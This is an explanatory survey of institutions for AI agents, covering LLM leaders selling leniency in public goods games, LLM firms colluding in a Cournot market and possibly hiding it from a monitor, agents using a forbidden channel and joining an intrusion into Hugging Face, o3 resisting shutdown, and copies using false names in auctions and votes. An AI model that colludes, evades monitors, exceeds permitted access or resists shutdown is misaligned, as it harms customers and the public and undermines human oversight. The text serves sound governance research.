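A common fund or regulator gives one party the power to punish, and that party may abuse it. Baltaji and Varshney (2026) examined this in *When Transparency Backfires*, using 4,320 public goods games with five players and 15 rounds. One player, the leader, could fine the others, and in some games the others could offer the leader payments. Each player received 10 points per round. Every point contributed returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to each player, so a free rider who kept all 10 gained 7, 5 or 3 points more than by contributing them.

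When GPT-5.6 Luna agents led the groups and pursued their own payoff, they fined free riders who offered them no payment an average of 7.7 points, and those who offered one 1.8. The larger fine is enough to deter free-riding in all three versions of the game. But a free rider who pays the leader 1 point and is fined 1.8 loses only 2.8 points, which is less than the gain from free-riding in any version. Instructing the leaders to put the group's earnings first reduced the harm but didn't end the favouritism.

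Claude Haiku 5.5 agents rarely offered payments, and leaders of that type didn't favour those who did. Their weakness was that they punished too much. A fine destroys points, so it benefits the group only if it raises contributions enough. When each contributed point returns 0.5 to each of the five players, an extra point contributed adds 1.5 to the group's total. A fine of 3 must therefore raise contributions by at least 2 to make up for the points it destroys.

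Baltaji and Varshney also made contributions, payments and fines public in half of the games. The effects were mixed, and mostly harmful when one player was programmed to free-ride and offer the leader 1 point each round. Openness lets members see who has escaped a fine, but it does not let them remove the leader. Members may also learn that paying the leader works.

### Rules against collusion

Sometimes agents cooperate at other people's expense, and the rules have to prevent this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied the problem in a *Cournot market*, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms run by language models could each make the same two products, and each had lower costs for a different one. If each firm leaves the other's lower-cost product alone, both become near-monopolists.

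The experiment takes its demand and costs from the earlier study it replicates. Each firm earns about 1,444 per round by competing and 1,800 by colluding to divide the market, a gain of 356, while customers pay 70 instead of 63. The experiment had 90 runs under each of three conditions: no rules, a written ban on collusion in the firms' instructions, and a program that monitored the market and enforced published penalties. Penalties began with a warning and rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, then to suspension. At a profit of 1,800, the lowest fine deters collusion if firms incur it in at least 56% of rounds, and the highest if they incur it in 20%.

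| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Enforced penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A written ban made no reliable difference, and two firms that both ran on GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban than without it.

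This is the section's best evidence that penalties can change how language models behave, but it has two weaknesses. First, the program issued 427 fines and acted in 81 of the 90 runs, so firms often complied only after being penalized, if they complied at all. Second, the program looked for the same signs of a divided market that the researchers used to measure collusion, so firms that learned to hide those signs while keeping prices high would have counted as a success. Total profits did fall by 16%, which suggests more competition, although the fines account for part of the drop.

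### Törnberg's seven principles

Experiments like these compare a few rules at a time. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes seven general principles and applies them to a scientific journal whose authors and reviewers are AI agents:

| Principle | Use in the journal | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Members contribute in return for benefits | Operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing others | Studies of human communities that share resources |
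| Authority is accountable | Editors must perform well, and authors can appeal | The same studies, and philosophy of science |
| Different functions stay separate | Reviewers judge soundness apart from importance | Research on human organisations |
| Judgments are independent | Reviewers come from different operators and model families | Formal models of how groups learn |
| Members can criticise and correct | The journal rewards replications and challenges | Philosophy of science |
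| People set the direction | People choose the goals and agents choose the methods | Political and philosophical argument |
| Rules adapt | Researchers compare rules in experiments and revise them | The case for treating reforms as experiments |

Törnberg calls the seven principles design propositions, and none of them rests on results from AI agents. Some have solid support from research on people, especially the first, which draws on Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities monitor and sanction their own members. The sixth is partly a judgment about who ought to decide, and as Törnberg says, experiments can't show whether a goal is legitimate. Törnberg runs an experimental journal that applies most of the principles, but presents it as an illustration and reports no results from it.

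In Baltaji and Varshney's experiment, public records did not make the leaders accountable, which is a reason for caution about the second principle. An incident that Törnberg describes shows more clearly why the last two principles matter. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in an OpenAI security test found a forbidden channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them then joined an intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, cooperating very well for a purpose nobody had given them.

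Gurney and Morstatter question the habit of starting from human institutions, which they regard as a single sample, shaped by human limits, from a much larger space of possible rules. To explore that space, they describe institutions by features such as who holds which position, who owes what to whom and which facts are recorded. In a simulation, they copied 16 route-planning agents and ran 64 tasks under three sets of rules. Each copy counted as a new supplier under one set, a licensed tool under another and a successor that shared the original's duties under the third. The agents did identical work each time, but the rules changed who owed the work and who received the payment.

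The simulation shows that software can carry out all three sets of rules. It provides no evidence about incentives, as Gurney and Morstatter acknowledge, and because every task succeeded, no agent ever had to account for breaking a duty. Their claim that better institutions may exist outside the sample of human institutions is a proposal for research.

### Speed, memory and fear of loss

A common objection to all these schemes is that penalties work on people because people act slowly, remember being punished and dislike losing what they have. AI agents may differ in all three respects.

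Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, note that developers can change an AI system in days, while laws and habits take months or years. When enforcement is slow, penalties must be much larger to deter defection. If an agent trades once a minute and a human inspector needs a day to act, the agent can defect 1,440 times before the first penalty, which must then outweigh 1,440 gains. Automatic enforcement can shorten the delay. In the Cournot experiment, the first sanction took effect after about five rounds on average. But people still have to notice when agents have found a way around the rules, and if they leave that to other agents, they face the problem of the favour-selling leader.

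Memory is easier to supply, because a public record can keep every offence for as long as the rules require, without depending on gossip. But the record affects an agent only if the agent takes it into account. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players*, being punished in one round had almost no effect on how much agents punished others in the next. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues dealt with this by stating each firm's current status in its instructions every round.

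The deterrence condition requires only that an agent choose the option that pays more and count the fine as a cost. The agent doesn't have to feel fear. The Cournot firms met this requirement because they were told to maximise profit and the fines reduced profit. An agent with other goals may not meet it, so with such agents, rules that prevent defection, like mediation, are safer than rules that punish it.

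None of these experiments put people and AI agents under the same penalties, and the two may need different ones. Suppose being caught free-riding embarrasses a person as much as losing 10 tokens would. If half of the offences are detected, a fine of 20.9 tokens deters that person, but an agent without shame requires a fine of 30.9. A single fine would be either too weak for the agents or harsher than necessary for people. Trivedi and colleagues argue that people resist or abandon arrangements they see as illegitimate, so a group that set its fines with only the agents in mind might lose its human members.

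## Votes, auctions and liability when agents can be copied

Giving each member a vote or fining each offender works only if someone can tell the participants apart and count them. This is easy with people, but an AI agent can be copied a thousand times within minutes. Copying need not involve deception, since each copy may be a separate program with its own memory and tasks. It still disrupts auctions, elections and lawsuits, because their rules assume that each participant has one identity.

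### One bidder with two names

The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule* is a standard way to auction several items at once. The auctioneer divides the items to maximize their total value to the bidders, and each winner pays the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Bidders then do best by bidding their true values, as long as each bids under only one name.

Suppose a bidder values a pair of items at 80, while a rival values the pair at 100 and either item alone at nothing. Under one name, the bidder loses. It then poses as two bidders, each offering 80 for a different item, and wins with a combined 160. Without the first false bidder, the rival would win the pair and get 100. With it, the others get only 80, the apparent value of the second false bidder's item. The first false bidder therefore pays the difference, 20, and so does the second. The real bidder pays 40 in total for a pair it values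 at 80, so it gains 40, and the items go to the party that values them less.

If the bidder offered 100 under each name, it would pay nothing. It would be taking some risk, because it would have to pay 90, more than the pair is worth to it, if a third bidder offered 90 for one of the items.

In *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) call a mechanism *false-name-proof* if every participant does best by taking part honestly under a single name, whatever the others do. They describe using false names as a restricted form of collusion that is easy to carry out, since a second email address costs almost nothing.

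The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule is safe if newcomers always add less to the total value when more bidders are already present. The example breaks this condition because the first false bidder adds nothing to the rival's 100, while the second raises the total to 160. The rule is safe, for instance, in a sale of identical units where each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last, but it can fail when some bidders need a complete set.

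### What protection costs

No auction of several different items can be false-name-proof and also always give the items to those who value them most. The proof by Yokoo and colleagues works with the numbers above:

1. Two separate bidders want one item each and value it at 80, while the rival offers 100 for the pair. The two should win. Neither can pay much more than 20, because a bidder who valued an item at just over 20 would also have to win and couldn't pay more than that. If the price were higher for someone who admitted to valuing it at 80, that person would understate the value.
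2. Now a single bidder values each item at 80 and the pair at 160. This bidder should win both and can't pay much more than 40, or it would pose as the two bidders in the first step.
3. Finally, a bidder values each item at 40 and the pair at 80. The rival should win. But this bidder can claim to value each item at 80, win both for about 40 and gain about 40 by lying.

The simplest safe rule is to sell everything as one lot. In the first step, the rival would get both items, and the sale would create 100 in value instead of 160. The loss can be much larger. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) shows that, under a mild technical condition, no false-name-proof auction of m items can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the highest possible value. A single lot guarantees 1/m. For ten items, the upper limit is about 18%, and a single lot guarantees 10%. If bidders can also withdraw some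 of their false bids, no rule can guarantee more than 1/m.

These are worst cases, and an auctioneer can often do better. In simulations in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000), a more flexible protocol created more value than selling everything in one lot.

### Voting when identities are free

Under *quadratic voting*, v votes cost v², so people buy many votes only on questions they care about strongly. A participant with n identities can buy v/n votes under each, at a total cost of v²/n. For example, ten votes cost 100 under one identity but 10 when split evenly across ten identities.

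A fee for each identity doesn't restore the original rule, under which v votes cost v². If the fee is k, someone buying many votes spends least by splitting them across v/√k identities, for a total of 2v√k. With a fee of 1, a hundred votes cost 200 instead of 10,000. Every vote then costs the same, as in an ordinary market. A higher fee deters splitting only for smaller purchases. Splitting v votes between two identities saves v²/2, so a fee of 50 deters only people who want fewer than ten votes.

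Ordinary voting does even worse. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) identified every rule that treats all options alike and lets nobody gain by casting extra votes or abstaining. With two options, the most responsive of these rules chooses an option if every vote is for it and otherwise flips a coin, even if the vote is 100 to 1.

If a further vote for option A raised its chance of winning, A's supporters would cast extra votes, and if it lowered that chance, some would not vote. To prevent both, further votes for A must leave its chance unchanged once it has one vote, and the same is true of B. A 100 to 1 vote must then have the same effect as a 1 to 1 vote, so a rule that treats the options alike can only flip a coin.

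With more than two options, the rule first draws two at random and ignores the rest. If there are ten options and everyone ranks the same one first, that option still wins at most 20% of the time.

### Charging for extra votes

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, show how much charging for extra votes can help. Each voter's first vote is free, and every further one costs c, measured as a share of what winning is worth to that voter. An extra vote can then raise an option's chance of winning by up to c without giving anyone a reason to buy it. Under the best rule for two options, an option that gets every vote always wins. Otherwise, the leader wins with probability 1/2 plus c times its lead, up to a maximum of 1.

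If k supporters share the cost of an extra vote, each pays only c/k, so the vote can raise their option's chance by no more than c/k. These are the leader's chances of winning when c is 0.1:

| Votes | Extra votes free | Each voter pays alone | Supporters share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 60 to 40 | 50% | 100% | 54% |
| 600 to 400 | 50% | 100% | 54% |
| 100 to 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

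When voters act alone, close results become less likely as the electorate grows, and the rule almost always follows the majority. A larger electorate doesn't make this more likely if voters can share costs. Coalitions of people have to agree on who pays and keep to that agreement. Copies of an AI system that all want the same result would probably find this easier, so the last column may describe them better.

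The lead an option needs also depends on the stakes. If an identity costs $1 and the decision is worth $10,000 to a voter, c is 0.0001, and an option needs a lead of 5,000 votes to be sure of winning.

### Four ways to limit identities

A price is one of several possible remedies. Each depends on a different assumption:

| Remedy | What it assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A price per identity | An extra identity costs more than anyone gains from it | The stakes rise, or a group shares the cost |
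| Personhood credentials | An issuer can give each person exactly one | People rent out their credentials |
| Votes tied to a human principal | Someone can trace each agent to the person it acts for | People lend their names to an operator |
| Limits on replication | Authorities can find out what runs on private computers | Owners make copies secretly or abroad |

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) discusses the value of credentials that would let people prove online that they are human without revealing who they are. Suppose a million people have one each, and 1% would rent theirs out for $20. An operator could then buy 10,000 votes for $200,000. The credential would only put a price on each extra identity, and the people who care least about their vote would set that price. Credentials also don't help where agents are meant to take part, as they might in an auction.

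Tying agents to a human principal lets them take part without multiplying that person's influence. Under quadratic voting, the organiser would add up the votes of one person's agents and charge the square of the total, so ten agents with one vote each would pay 100 in total. An auctioneer would treat all bids for the same principal as one bid. This doesn't stop different people from colluding, or limit the influence of a company whose agents advise millions of voters, each of whom casts only one vote.

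### Sharing power with minds that can multiply

The first three remedies suit agents that only serve someone else. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers AI systems whose own interests matter morally and who might therefore have a claim to vote. If each of these minds had an equal vote, they could soon become an overwhelming majority and control taxation and property law. For example, if 1,000 digital minds doubled in number every month, they would outnumber ten million human voters after 14 months.

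Any payment per head has the same problem. A fund that gives ten million people $1,000 each could give only $100 each if 90 million copies joined them. A digital mind may be able to live on that sum when a person can't. Dividing the money according to need might not protect people either, because the money that keeps one person alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

Shulman and Bostrom ask what rules we would accept if people could multiply as easily as software. If parents could produce a baby every few minutes, governments would probably impose quotas or require a deposit large enough to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would have to stop them from winning elections with "voting-clones". One solution is for the creator to share a single vote with the copies. If someone made nine copies, each of the ten would have a tenth of a vote,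 so copying would bring no political advantage.

This rule becomes harder to defend as copies lead different lives and form different opinions. It also doesn't cover new minds that a company designs to support its cause. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once anyone can mass-produce reliable supporters, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. Regulation would require monitoring private computers.

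They also hold that how a mind came into existence shouldn't by itself affect its moral status. But they argue that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment. For instance, the law might limit the political power of illegal copies to remove the incentive to make them.

These propositions are tentative, and one online reply, *Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, calls some of them too conservative and too anthropomorphic. It objects that they adapt the idea of universal human rights to a world where the concepts behind those rights may no longer apply. Shared votes are open to this objection because they require someone to decide where one mind ends and another begins.

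Human privileges would also be hard to protect from a digital majority that could vote to abolish them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve these privileges. This would avoid the commitment problem, because the majority would have no wish to abolish them. It would work only if developers could give minds lasting preferences, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether engineering a mind's consent in this way would be wrong.

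### Which AI did it?

Courts face the problem of counting AI systems even if those systems have no political rights. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which a user lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults systems from other companies. Three months later, investigators discover that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which one chose that connection.

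Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks. *Thin identification* links an agent's action to a person who can answer for it. *Thick identification* finds the group of AI processes that pursue the same goals, so that a penalty affects whatever caused the harm. They argue that thin identification isn't enough, because the responsible person may be abroad or have no money, and often couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do.

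A court could count agents by model, running copy, team or goal, but each method has problems. If it counted each model as one agent, it would treat a copy told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen as a single agent, though they might compete for the same budget. A running copy may disappear within seconds. A team may combine models from several companies and replace every member while its project continues. Goals are the right basis for deterrence, but researchers can't reliably read them from a model's internal workings, and similar behaviour can serve different goals.

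Punishment can fail to deter if a court mistakes two agents for one, or one for two. For example, if Anna always takes the blame for what her twin Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. The court should then treat the twins as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them prospers, Anna may willingly take the blame after giving her own money to Betty, so the court should treat them as one.

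AI systems may differ in the same way. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown less when its instructions mentioned shutting down "the machine" rather than the model. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the computer held their only copy. A threat to delete one copy might therefore deter some systems much more than others.

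### Companies run by AI systems

The law can also define what counts as one participant instead of trying to discover it. Gurney and Morstatter's copying simulation had 40 economic participants if each copy counted as a new supplier or a successor, but only 24 if it counted as a licensed tool.

Arbel and colleagues propose the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Salib and Goldstein had earlier proposed giving such rights to the AI systems themselves.

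A public registry would record each A-corp's owners and a digital key for checking its signature. The managing AI could authorise other agents to do specific things, such as spend up to $100. A bank or seller would check an agent's authority against the registry, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. Anything an agent did with valid credentials would count as the A-corp's act, so a court wouldn't need to know how many agents were involved.

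The owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could still hold them personally liable, for instance if they had ordered the wrongdoing or given the A-corp too little capital.

### Why control might follow goals

Arbel and colleagues expect each A-corp to develop consistent goals because its managers would be careful about sharing control. Suppose an A-corp has assets of 100, and its manager considers giving another agent full access. The other agent adds 10 if it shares the manager's goals and takes everything if it doesn't. If p is the probability that it shares them, full access is worthwhile only if 10p is more than 100(1 − p), so p must be above about 91%. If limited access would add 2 and risk a loss of only 5, p must be above about 71%. Managers would therefore give broad powers to agents that share their goals and narrower powers to others.

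Managers who chose badly would lose their A-corps' assets, and those A-corps would fail. The survivors should then respond to fines as a single agent would. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models react to changing legal penalties, but it doesn't test whether A-corps would become coherent in this way. Competition may also favour some A-corps that hide their offences well, because it favours those that keep their assets.

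The managers' incentive to be careful disappears if the owners withdraw the A-corp's money. Arbel and colleagues recognise this and reply that an owner might let productive AI systems spend part of the earnings on their own goals. An owner would plausibly do so if the reward made the systems work better, but would have no reason to pay systems that work just as well without it.

### One owner with many A-corps

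The copying problem can recur with companies. Suppose a project earns an owner 10 but has a 20% chance of causing 100 in damage. An A-corp with assets of 100 would pay an average of 20 in damages, which is more than the project earns. An A-corp with assets of 5 would pay an average of only 1, so the project would be profitable. Liability deters the project only if the A-corp has assets of at least 50. Without that minimum, an owner could run each such project through a new A-corp with assets of 5, unless setting one up cost at least 9.

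Arbel and colleagues point out that registration and capital requirements would make new A-corps costly, and that courts could pursue the owners of underfunded ones. A fixed registration fee would not deter owners of large projects from using new A-corps to avoid liability, because the profit from doing so grows with the size of the project. The required capital would have to grow with the possible harm.

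The registry could also help with auctions and votes, if organisers counted owners instead of A-corps. But under the proposal, an A-corp wouldn't normally have to reveal its owner to the other party in a deal, so an auctioneer could sell to two A-corps without knowing that the same person owned both. To protect privacy, the registry could tell the auctioneer only whether any two bidders had a common owner.

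### Making registration compulsory

Some businesses would insist on dealing with registered A-corps, because they would know whom to sue. Arbel and colleagues doubt this would be enough. Pedestrians can't choose which AI-driven car hits them, dishonest agents can forge credentials, and some customers prefer untraceable sellers, while others would rather not ask whether a seller can be traced.

They therefore propose requiring AI agents that act in public to have an A-corp's credentials, and requiring businesses to check those credentials, as banks check their customers' identities. A milder version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, health care and driving.

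Some of the legal groundwork exists. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations governed by software. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires developers to assess the risk that a model will escape their control. But as Arbel and colleagues note, it has no rule for attributing an escape when the system runs as millions of copies.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mainly for crime. Such companies might also register wherever the rules were weakest. Arbel and colleagues answer that a large country could make registration a condition of access to its markets and computing power. This would give honest businesses a strong reason to register, but it would do less to stop a criminal group that has its own computers and trades with partners who don't check registration.

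An A-corp could also give a patient, hostile AI system money it would otherwise struggle to get. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could see and confiscate this money, and that other A-corps would have reason to stop a system that threatened their trade. Both replies depend on the system acting before it is strong enough to ignore courts and competitors.

Even law-abiding A-corps might come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues propose that governments tax A-corps and share the proceeds, and they expect people to keep the vote and use it to restrict A-corps where necessary. Their proposal therefore depends on electoral rules that prevent AI systems from outvoting people or renting people's votes.
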